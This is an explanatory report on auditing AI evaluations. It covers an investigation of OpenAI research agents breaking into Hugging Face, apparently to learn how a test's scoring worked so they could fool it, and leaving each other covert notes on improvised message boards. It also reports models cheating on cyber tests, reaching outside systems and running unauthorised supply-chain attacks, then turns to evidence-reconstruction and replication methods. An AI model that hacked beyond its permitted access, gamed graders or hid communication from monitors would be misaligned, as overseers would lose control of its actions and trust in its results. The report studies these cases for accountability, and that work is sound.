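Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Mythos 5's reasoning had misled Anthropic's monitors in a similar way. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

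They ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, for behaviour such as deceiving people or trying to alert them, but had little time to use the results of several. Behaviour that their report doesn't mention may still have happened.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model was a sensible precaution after it had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators could not test whether small changes in the model's situation would have prevented the attack.

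### How OpenAI's own report compares

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. The reports agree on the main events, the two models involved and the leading role of the research model. Their agreement provides less confirmation than two independent reports would, because both rely on OpenAI's data and the outside investigation informed OpenAI's report. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

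The strongest independent evidence came from Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting the break-in. Before the two companies shared their findings, Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

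The reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that thought Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers mattered less. Their account fits the messages better. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and many were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But this account also relies on what models wrote about their reasons, and Anthropic had to revise a conclusion based on that kind of evidence.

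OpenAI's report covers more of the period before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and preserved its storage. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

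The outside investigators could not judge that response. The period OpenAI chose began on 26 June, so it included the alert, but the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

### Who controls the evidence

Researchers without access to internal records have to search what companies publish. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an AI agent searched public documents and found 24 incidents described in enough detail to use, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers probably reflect how much each company discloses more than how its models behave. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

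Evaluators and researchers have worried that AI companies could influence outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The OpenAI investigation gives some support to this concern. The company set the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance, supplied every file and could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had more than 100.

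Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text. They took no payment other than the credits. They also admit that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this risk affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings. In OpenAI's favour, it let them in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice. It also helped to show that its first dataset contained only about 30% of the activity, which a company trying to hide the extent of the attack would be unlikely to do.

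In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They can publish on risks and incidents without approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. Earlier arrangements were stricter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

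Readers may be unable to fully check a report even when the evaluator had extensive access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that they relied on redacted material and describe in general terms what was missing.

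The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that that assessment is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR had apparently not published its findings on Anthropic's four incidents by early November, so Anthropic's September assessment remained the fullest account of them.

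## Establishing what an evaluation contained when its records are missing

The outside investigators at OpenAI could measure the gaps in their transcripts because the agents' message board had survived. Investigators often have much less. Suppose the invented company moved its files to a new storage system and lost the whole record of its cyber test, including the plan, the transcripts and the list of runs. After a search, the auditor has four things:

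- a slide with the figure 31.0%
- a code commit with 43 task folders
- an email in which an engineer drops three tasks
- logs of 212 container starts, 12 of them restarts

These are enough to work out the size of the test, but they reveal little about how the model passed.

### Securing what is left

The auditor's first job is to preserve the remaining evidence. Computing clusters often delete their logs on a schedule, and a colleague tidying the code could delete an old branch without knowing that anyone needs it. She asks the engineers to suspend automatic deletion, which the law may require if a lawsuit is likely. She then makes read-only copies, hashes them, and records who made each copy and when. She copies whole mailboxes and repositories because she doesn't yet know which files will matter.

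Before reading any of the evidence, she writes down the questions she wants to answer: how many tasks, runs and passes there were, which checkpoint the company tested, how it graded the answers and whether the network was closed. The evidence may be very good for one of these questions and absent for another.

### Where traces survive

An evaluation leaves traces in many systems besides the one that stores its results. The code repository keeps old versions of the tasks and the harness. The cluster's scheduler and the finance department both have figures for the computing time. Staff discuss problems in messages and present results on slides.

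An investigator can use a bill to estimate roughly how many runs an evaluation included. In December 2026, UK AISI published the results of a test in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the only surviving record were a bill for $2,000, an investigator could guess that it covered about twelve runs, but she couldn't rule out ten or fourteen, because some runs cost more than others.

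The security team may also have useful files. UK AISI describes a cyber evaluation that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. A company would probably store such an alert separately from the evaluation record, so it could still exist if the transcripts are lost.

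Outside evaluators keep their own copies of their results and sometimes publish them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on Irregular's network attack challenges and 52% on its evasion challenges, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures would remain available if OpenAI lost all its files, but they describe Irregular's tests and can't replace the results of OpenAI's own tests.

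Web pages can help even when they contain very little. UK AISI's blog index lists a 28 September 2026 post on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, with a one-sentence summary. If the post disappeared, the index would still show that the test took place, when UK AISI announced the result, and that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, but not how much more often.

Finally, the auditor should ask the people who worked on the evaluation what they remember, as early as possible, because people leave and forget. When two researchers asked psychologists for the data behind published articles, one replied that a colleague had left academia and that nobody knew where the data were.

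### Ranking the traces and putting them in order

The auditor gives more weight to a trace if it was made close to the event and doesn't depend on the other traces. The container logs are strong on both counts, because software wrote them during the test and the team that runs the cluster had no stake in the score. The slide is weaker because somebody made it afterwards to present a result, but it is her only source for the 31.0%.

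The company's published system card has the same figure. But Ojewale and colleagues point out that developers often compile such documents by hand from internal notes and dashboards. Whoever wrote the card may have copied the number from the slide, so the auditor counts the card and the slide as one source.

News reports about a test often depend on one source too. Help Net Security describes Zero Energy as a hardened network. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur introduces it as a "small, weakly defended company network" with stronger security controls, but later calls it hardened too. Both reports rely on UK AISI's account, so an investigator should read it to settle the difference.

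Next, the auditor builds a timeline. The commit is dated 25 February and the email 27 February. The containers started between 9 and 11 March, and the slide is from 12 March. She checks which time zone each record uses, because servers often record universal time while email programs show local time. The date on a commit is easy to fake, since the engineer's own computer supplies it, so the code server's record of when the commit arrived is better evidence.

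The engineer dropped the three tasks ten days before the first logged run, so scores from the logged runs can't have influenced her decision. She may still have seen results from earlier trials.

### Testing rival accounts of the cyber test

The simplest account is that the score excludes three of the 43 tasks and 12 restarts among the 212 starts. That leaves 40 tasks and 200 runs, or five attempts per task, and 31.0% of 200 is 62 passes. An auditor who had only the score and the number of tasks could show that there were at least five attempts per task, but the logs suggest there were exactly five.

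Each step includes an assumption. A restart might have continued an interrupted run or begun a new one, and the company might have ignored the email and used all 43 tasks. The auditor can check whether these possibilities could produce a score of 31.0%.

| Account | Runs counted | Nearest possible scores | Fits 31.0%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, five attempts each; restarts continued the same runs | 200 | 62 passes, 31.0% | Yes |
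| Each restart counted as another run | 212 | 65 passes, 30.7%; 66 passes, 31.1% | No |
| The company discarded 12 restarted runs | 188 | 58 passes, 30.9%; 59 passes, 31.4% | No |
| 43 tasks, five attempts each | 215 | 66 passes, 30.7%; 67 passes, 31.2% | No |
| 43 tasks, three attempts each | 129 | 40 passes, 31.0% | Yes |
| 40 tasks, five attempts each; the company left out three crashed runs | 197 | 61 passes, 31.0% | Yes |

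Two accounts remain possible. The account with 43 tasks and three attempts conflicts with the email and leaves 71 container starts unexplained. Those starts could have been test runs of the harness, but to accept this account, the auditor would have to assume that they were and that the team ignored the email. If the logs recorded which task ran in each container, she could tell within minutes which account is correct.

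The account with three crashed runs is harder to dismiss, because test runs do crash and evaluators often exclude them. Of the totals from 188 to 200, only 197 and 200 could produce the score. The auditor can therefore report that there were 62 passes out of 200 if the company counted every run, and should add that 61 out of 197 is also possible.

### Grading each conclusion

A single level of confidence for the whole reconstruction would hide these differences. The auditor gives each conclusion one of five grades:

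- **Documented:** a reliable record from the time states it directly.
- **Corroborated:** at least two traces with separate origins support it.
- **Single-source:** it rests on one trace that she can't check against another.
- **Inferred:** it follows from other findings by calculation or argument, with stated assumptions.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't favour any answer.

| Conclusion | Grade | Basis |
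|---|---|---|
| Containers for the test started between 9 and 11 March | Documented | Container logs |
| The test had 40 tasks | Corroborated | The commit and email give 40; the logs give 200 starts, which divide evenly by 40 but not by 43 |
| The company made 200 runs | Corroborated | The logs give 200 without restarts; counting or discarding the restarts can't produce the slide's score |
| The score was 31.0% | Single-source | Slide; the system card may be a copy |
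| Each task had five attempts | Inferred | 200 divided by 40, if every task had the same number |
| The model passed 62 runs | Inferred | 31.0% of 200, if the company counted every run |
| The three dropped tasks were faulty | Single-source | The engineer's explanation in the email |
| Which checkpoint the company tested | Unknown | No trace identifies the weights |
| Whether the network was closed | Unknown | No trace of a check |
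| Whether the passes were legitimate | Unknown | No transcripts |

An inferred conclusion cannot be more certain than the evidence behind it. For example, if the slide had a typing error and the real score was 37.0%, the model passed 74 runs and exceeded the company's threshold.

The most serious loss is probably that nobody can tell how many of the passes were legitimate. UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. At Sol's rate, about 25 of the 200 runs would have included an attempt, and without the records nobody could tell how many of those were among the 62 passes.

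The auditor also can't recover the results for individual tasks, so she can't calculate pass@5 or a proper confidence interval. She doesn't know how the model would have done on the three dropped tasks either. With five attempts each, they would have added 15 runs. The score would have been 28.8% if the model had failed all 15 and 35.8% if it had passed them. She still has the task folders, so she can check whether those three tasks were really faulty.

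### The GRIM test and UK AISI's percentages

The arithmetic that eliminated some of the rival accounts is called the GRIM test in psychology. Brown and Heathers (2016) use it to find averages that can't be right. In their invented example, 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and an article reports their average as 5.19. Answers totaling 145 average 5.18 and answers totaling 146 average 5.21, so no set of answers averages 5.19.

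To apply the test, a reader multiplies the reported average by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people again, and rounds to as many decimal places as the article does. If the result differs from the reported average, the article contains an error. The test also works for percentages, because each person or run counts as 0 or 1. For example, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, since 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%.

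Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles, 71 of which had figures they could test. Of those, 36 seemed to contain at least one impossible figure. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases, received data or technical details for nine, and confirmed errors in all nine. The test can't distinguish fraud from carelessness, and several of these errors came from a wrong sample size, for instance because the authors had excluded people without updating the total. An evaluator who finds an impossible score should therefore first suspect the number of runs she used.

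The test can also be used in reverse, to look for a number of runs that fits a published score. In September 2026, UK AISI reported how often OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which doesn't give the number of runs.

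If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs and UK AISI rounded halves up, the smallest number of runs that fits both scores is 48. Sol's score of 6.3% means its attack rate was at least 6.25% and below 6.35%, which is possible with 16, 32 or 48 runs but no other number up to 48. Astra's score of 29.2% means its rate was at least 29.15% and below 29.25%, which is impossible with 16 or 32 runs. With 48 runs, 14 attacks give 29.17% and three give exactly 6.25%.

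That result depends heavily on how the percentages were rounded and on whether both models had the same number of runs. Brown and Heathers note that some software, including the programming language R, rounds a final 5 to the nearest even digit, which would turn 6.25% into 6.2%. Under that rule, 48 runs per model is impossible, and the smallest number that fits is 253, with 74 attacks by Astra and 16 by Sol. If 6.25% was instead rounded up to 6.3% and the models had different numbers of runs, there could have been as few as 24 runs for Astra and 16 for Sol.

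The design of the test also casts doubt on the figure of 48. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes 100 initial scenarios and two sets used for the main results, one of which contained the ten scenarios that had most often produced out-of-scope behaviour. If the percentages come from ten scenarios with equal numbers of runs, the total must be a multiple of ten. The smallest total that fits the percentages is 240, or 24 runs per scenario, and even this requires rounding halves up. The figure of 48 is therefore only an inference, and the actual number would have to come from UK AISI's own count of runs.

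The number of runs affects how to interpret GPT-5.5's result. If the model made no attacks in 48 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 6%, roughly the same as Sol's score. If it made none in 240 runs, the upper limit is about 1.2%.

The method becomes weaker as the number of runs grows. With 200 runs, possible scores are half a percentage point apart, so only about one in five percentages with one decimal place can occur. With 500 runs, about half can occur, and with 1,000 or more, all of them can. Working backwards from percentages to the number of runs also becomes less precise as that number grows. If halves are rounded up, only five totals below 250 fit UK AISI's two percentages, but another five fit between 250 and 301.

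An auditor with six percentages from the same evaluation runs could eliminate many more totals than she could with one. Similarly, if an article has six mistyped averages from 75 people, each has a 75% chance of looking possible, but the chance that all six do is 17.8%.

A score of 0% or 100% can't be used to work out how many runs an evaluation had, because it fits any number. In the Zero Energy test, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, and counting it as a failure would lower that model's score to 91.7%. The two perfect scores also don't show that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended.

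*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, says the test is valid only for whole-number data with a known sample size. Working backwards from a percentage to the number of runs doesn't meet the second condition, so it can suggest or rule out a number but can't confirm one. This method also fails if the published figure is an average of the tasks' separate scores and the tasks had different numbers of attempts. Evaluators could make this guesswork unnecessary by publishing the total number of runs, as UK AISI did when it disclosed that its August incident occurred during 122 runs with seven models.

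### "No record found" and "no test done"

Finding no record of a test is strong evidence that it never happened only if the test would probably have left a record where the investigator looked. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company tested a model. If the company publishes one in ten of its tests, finding no published result should lower her estimate only to about 47%, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47. If she instead searches cluster logs that would reveal 99% of tests, finding nothing should lower it to about 1%.

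An October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis is easy to misread in this way. The Indian Express reports that the firm looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, had released since 2021. For 31 of them, or 3.6%, it found a published safety result that it could match to the model. Only nine had such a result at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that didn't amount to a matched result.

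The count supports the criticism that someone choosing one of these models usually couldn't find a safety result for it. It doesn't show that the developers left 96% of their models untested, since they could have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis also applied a strict definition, which excluded general claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it for safety. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count can't show which country's companies disclose more.

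The same distinction applies to checkpoint 9, the model the invented company released, for which the auditor finds no record of a cyber test. If the cluster's logs are complete from 11 to 30 March and no container loaded the cyber tasks, she can write that nobody ran the test on that cluster between those dates. An engineer could still have run it on a rented machine. If the logs have a gap, she should write "no record found" and give the dates of the gap. Only a statement from the time, such as a decision record in which the company admits that nobody tested checkpoint 9, would document that there was no test.

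### Restoring a drug trial: Study 329

Medical researchers have a published procedure for repairing the record of an old experiment. In 2013, Peter Doshi and colleagues proposed in the *BMJ* that outsiders restore clinical trials that drug companies had left unpublished or misreported. Under their initiative, called RIAT (restoring invisible and abandoned trials), the company first gets a chance to publish or correct the trial itself. If it doesn't, other researchers can write a new report from the trial's documents, following the original protocol and keeping an audit record that links each part of the new report to its source.

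The best-known restoration is of Study 329, a trial that SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, began in 1994. Doctors gave 275 adolescents with major depression either paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 article described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective, based partly on measures that weren't in the protocol.

Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published their restoration in the *BMJ* in 2015. They worked from the protocol, the company's internal study report and individual patient data, and analysed the outcomes the protocol had specified. On the main depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo, and chance could easily explain differences of that size.

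To find out about harms, Le Noury and colleagues went back to the forms that doctors had filled in for each patient, about 77,000 pages in all. They read the forms of 93 patients, mostly people who had left the trial early, which took about 1,000 hours. They found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine than the 2001 article had reported. The company had classified some of these events as "emotional lability". The researchers concluded that neither drug had worked and that both had caused harm.

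An AI auditor could follow much of this procedure. She should first ask the developer to correct the record, use the original plan if it survives, and go back to the transcripts instead of trusting the categories in a summary. The restored trial shows how much a reanalysis can change when the detailed records exist.

However, the comparison fails in two ways. First, the Study 329 team had records from which to correct the misreported results. Drug companies keep patient forms because regulators expect to inspect them, but an AI company may have kept no transcripts and may never have written a protocol. Without those, nobody could carry out a similar restoration. Second, paroxetine is the same molecule now as it was in 1994, so a corrected trial still applies to the drug on sale, whereas a corrected score for checkpoint 7 may not apply to a model that the company has since retrained several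 times.

### Rebuilding the design records of nuclear plants

During the 1980s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that some owners of American nuclear plants couldn't produce the calculations behind important safety systems. Many plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and their owners had often left the detailed calculations with the engineering firms and suppliers that designed the plants. An owner who doesn't know why a pump has a certain capacity can't safely judge whether a smaller replacement will do.

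In 1991, the NRC published NUREG-1397, an assessment of how a small group of utilities and a reactor supplier controlled their designs and rebuilt missing records, a process known as design reconstitution. Engineers collect the surviving drawings, calculations, licence documents and supplier files for one safety system at a time. They write down what the system has to do and the limits it has to meet, and list the documents they can't find. They then decide which missing calculations are important enough to safety to redo. Finally, they compare the rebuilt documents with the plant, partly by walking through it to check what is installed.

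These programmes produced usable records at many plants, but problems remained at others. Inspections at Millstone in Connecticut and at other sites found equipment and procedures that didn't match the design documents. The NRC then wrote to the owners of the country's power reactors in October 1996, asking them to explain how they knew that their plants matched their documents.

The auditor can borrow the practice of ranking gaps by how much they matter. Identifying the checkpoint may be worth several weeks' work, but recovering the colour scheme of the missing slides isn't worth a day. She can also borrow the rule that a new calculation is a new document. If an engineer recalculated the load on a pipe in 1991, the new calculation could show that the pipe was strong enough, but not that anyone had checked it in 1970.

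Engineers can measure the pipe and correct the drawing because the plant is still standing, but an AI company can rarely do this final check. The invented company's simulated network existed for three days in March, and its containers are gone. If the company still has the weights, it can rerun the test, but that would show what checkpoint 7 does in a rebuilt environment. The nuclear engineers can rely on a new measurement because they mainly need to know whether the plant is safe now, but no later measurement can fully show the auditor what the company had found when it released the model.

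### Hindsight, interested parties and memory

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students, before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow, to estimate the chances of various outcomes of the trips. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they really had to events they believed had happened. An auditor who knows that someone used checkpoint 9 to break into a hospital could similarly read an engineer's mild remark about web search as a clear warning.

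One safeguard is to sort the evidence by date and judge each decision using only what existed on the day it was made. Another is to give the file to a second reviewer who doesn't know about the accident and ask what she would have decided. The auditor should also collect the warnings that turned out to be wrong. If staff raised twenty concerns in March and only one proved right, the company's failure to act on that one looks more understandable, though it may still have been wrong.

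Almost everyone who can help with a reconstruction has an interest in the result. The engineer who dropped the three tasks would prefer to learn that they were faulty, while the hospital's lawyer hopes they were the ones the model solved. Investigators may have interests too. Two members of the Study 329 team disclosed that they had worked as experts for people suing over paroxetine. That made it more important that the team's method let readers compare its conclusions with the documents.

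The auditor should give more weight to statements written before the dispute began and to statements that went against the writer's own interests. She should record who supplied each file, who chose it and what else they could have supplied. When Brown and Heathers requested data from one group of authors, the group replied that computer crashes had left them with only an early version, and sent notes on how it differed from the final one. Adjusting the sample sizes according to these notes resolved the impossible averages. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on notes from the people whose article was in question, so "single-source" would be a fair grade.

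The auditor should let the people she criticises respond before she finishes, because they may know of an innocent explanation. Brown and Heathers admit that they misread one of the articles they challenged. Some averages that looked impossible were correct, because its authors had combined several questions into one measure. The auditor should publish any response next to her finding, and change the finding only if the response includes evidence.

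Memory is the least reliable trace, partly because an interviewer can alter it. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident, then asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and another how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, they asked whether the students had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 in the "hit" group. Asking "When did you notice that the network was open?" could easily create a similar false memory.

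The auditor should interview people separately and begin with open questions such as "What do you remember about setting up the test?" Before showing them any emails, slides or other documents, she should write down their answers word for word and ask whether they saw each event themselves or heard about it from someone else. If an engineer first says there were "about fifty" tasks and changes this to 40 after reading an email, the auditor can't count the engineer as a second source for 40.

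Two people may have incompatible memories even after careful interviews, as happened in the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo was exempt from review. The auditor should then report both accounts and leave the question open unless an independent trace supports one of them. Agreement between witnesses is also weaker evidence than it looks if they have spent a year discussing the test with each other.

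### Labelling and dating the result

The finished document should have a title such as "Reconstruction, written on 14 June, of a cyber test run from 9 to 11 March". It should list the auditor, the traces with their hashes, the searches that found nothing, the competing accounts of what happened and the grade given to each conclusion. The auditor files it as a new entry and leaves the gap in the original record visible.

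Filling in the company's standard evaluation form now and dating it 13 March, when the company accepted the result, would mislead later readers even if its content were correct. They would think that people had this information when they released the model. A reader who discovered the true date would also have good reason to doubt the company's genuine records.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how to add information later without misleading readers. In the card's list of changes, under 22 September 2026, OpenAI states that it revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health tests, to correct for a misconfiguration. Readers can tell that the new figures weren't in the card when the model came out earlier that month, but they may need a saved copy of the earlier version to find the old ones.

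The auditor's own document will need a list of this kind. If someone finds 30 of the 200 transcripts on an old laptop in August, she can add a dated entry, change the grades that the transcripts affect and keep the June version. She could then check those 30 runs for signs of cheating or internet access, which she couldn't do before. She would also have to ask why these transcripts survived, since an engineer may have saved them because something unusual had happened.

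## Running an old evaluation again

Suppose the invented company finds a complete backup of its cyber test, including the 200 transcripts, the harness, an image of the simulated network and the weights of checkpoint 7. Besides searching the transcripts, an auditor could grade the old answers again, give checkpoint 7 the same test again, or test its hacking ability with new tasks.

### Rescoring, repetition and conceptual replication

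Rescoring means grading the stored transcripts again. The model's answers stay fixed, so a different score must come from the grader, the scoring rule or the arithmetic. The cyber test's grader only compares flags, so under the original rule it should find 62 passes every time. If a language model had graded the answers, its verdicts could vary, and the auditor would need to grade each transcript several times. Rescoring can show that the company counted correctly in March, but not that the model would have scored the same on another day.

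Repeating an evaluation means running the same model on the same tasks in the same harness and environment. A score close to 31.0% would make it less likely that the original result was due to chance or depended on a setting nobody recorded, but it wouldn't prove that anyone made 200 runs in March.

In a conceptual replication, evaluators investigate the same question with new tasks. If checkpoint 7 broke into 60% of 40 new networks, the old count could still be correct, but the company would have less reason to call the model a weak hacker. The 35% threshold wouldn't apply to the new tasks, because the company chose it for the original ones and the new ones might be easier.

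### Restoring the test

A repetition has six steps.

1. Restore the model, harness and environment. The auditor checks checkpoint 7's hash, loads the saved version of the harness and starts the network from its image. She lists everything she had to replace.
2. Check the restored system against a few stored outputs. She enters commands from old transcripts and sees whether the simulated machines give the same replies.
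3. Fix what will count as agreement, before anyone has a new score.
4. Run the test with the original budget and number of attempts, and log every run.
5. Compare the results task by task as well as in total.
6. Explain any difference, by changing one thing at a time.

Small details can matter in the first two steps. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the token limits and the exact versions of eight Python libraries. It also allows 30 seconds for each calculation on ordinary 2025 hardware. A calculation that takes 40 seconds on that hardware would fail, but it might finish in time on a faster machine in 2030.

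Some tasks may not work on the new machines. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from real projects, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only the 484 that Epoch has validated on its own systems.

METR's move from its own harness, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect illustrates the last two steps. METR (2026) could run five models on the old tasks in both harnesses only because Vivaria still worked. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. The intervals around these figures were too wide to show whether the harness mattered, but a task-by-task comparison of the scores found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria.

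Repeating an evaluation also takes time. METR does about 1,000 runs to measure a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and tasks need fixing.

### Why identical settings can give different answers

Even a perfect restoration won't reproduce the old transcripts word for word, because a model's choice of words is partly random. One different word early in a run may lead the model to issue a different command, get a different reply and take different steps from then on.

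When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt at another third. Its results varied between attempts on the remaining third.

An evaluator can remove the random choice by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. The answers can still differ, because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order can affect the result because the chip rounds as it adds. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 adding from left to right, but as 1,010 if it added the two fours first. The errors in a real model are far smaller, but they can change which of two almost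 equally probable tokens the software picks.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When they used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

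The auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that she has the wrong model just because its wording has changed.

### 78 passes instead of 62

The auditor has to decide how close the new score must be to 31.0%. "No significant difference" is a poor rule, because a very small test would nearly always meet it. She counts the two tests as agreeing if the whole 95% interval for the difference between their scores is within ten percentage points of zero. With 200 runs in each test and two scores of 31.0%, the interval would be about 9.1 points either way, so the repetition would narrowly meet her rule.

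Suppose checkpoint 7 now passes 78 of 200 runs, or 39.0%. The gap is 8 points. If all the runs are independent, its standard error is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 200) ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to +17 points. It includes zero, so chance could explain the gap. It also extends well beyond ten points, so the tests don't agree under the auditor's rule, and she has to report that the comparison is inconclusive.

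The new score is above the company's threshold, and the two tests together have 140 passes in 400 runs, or exactly 35.0%. The repetition weakens the claim that checkpoint 7 is below the threshold, though it doesn't show that the March score was wrong.

Comparing the two tests task by task could settle whether something changed. Suppose the March record shows that the model always passed six tasks, passed about half its attempts at 13, and never passed the other 21. If those were its true pass rates, only the results on the 13 mixed tasks would vary by chance. The standard error of the gap would fall to about 2.9 points, and a gap of 8 points would occur by chance about once in 200 repetitions. The auditor should then look for a difference in the harness or environment, starting with any tasks the model had never passed before.

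### METR's two corrections

METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026, METR remeasured the model on a larger set of tasks and estimated 5 hours and 20 minutes. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

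Readers can learn little about Opus 4.5 from the 11% increase, because METR (2026) had warned a week earlier that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for models like this one. The new tasks made a more useful change to the 95% interval, narrowing it from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes.

METR's rerun was partly a repetition, because it kept many of the old tasks, and partly a conceptual replication. METR needed the earlier task versions and results, and access to the models. Comparing the harnesses suggested that Inspect accounted for little of the change in results, which METR attributes mainly to the new tasks and chance.

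The March correction needed no new runs. METR had stored how often each model passed each task, along with the time the task would take a human. It fits a curve to these results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explained in March that its software had mistakenly included a penalty for large values of *β*. The penalty made the curves too shallow and raised the time horizon estimates for strong models. Removing it cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates this correction, so anyone who quotes it should give its date.

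METR also used the stored results to try other reasonable choices. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. METR then changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The time horizon fell from about 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which extended it towards longer tasks. Nobody could have discovered this from the published 12-hour figure alone. METR publishes its data and analysis code, and an outsider, Gus Hamilton, has tried fitting a different curve.

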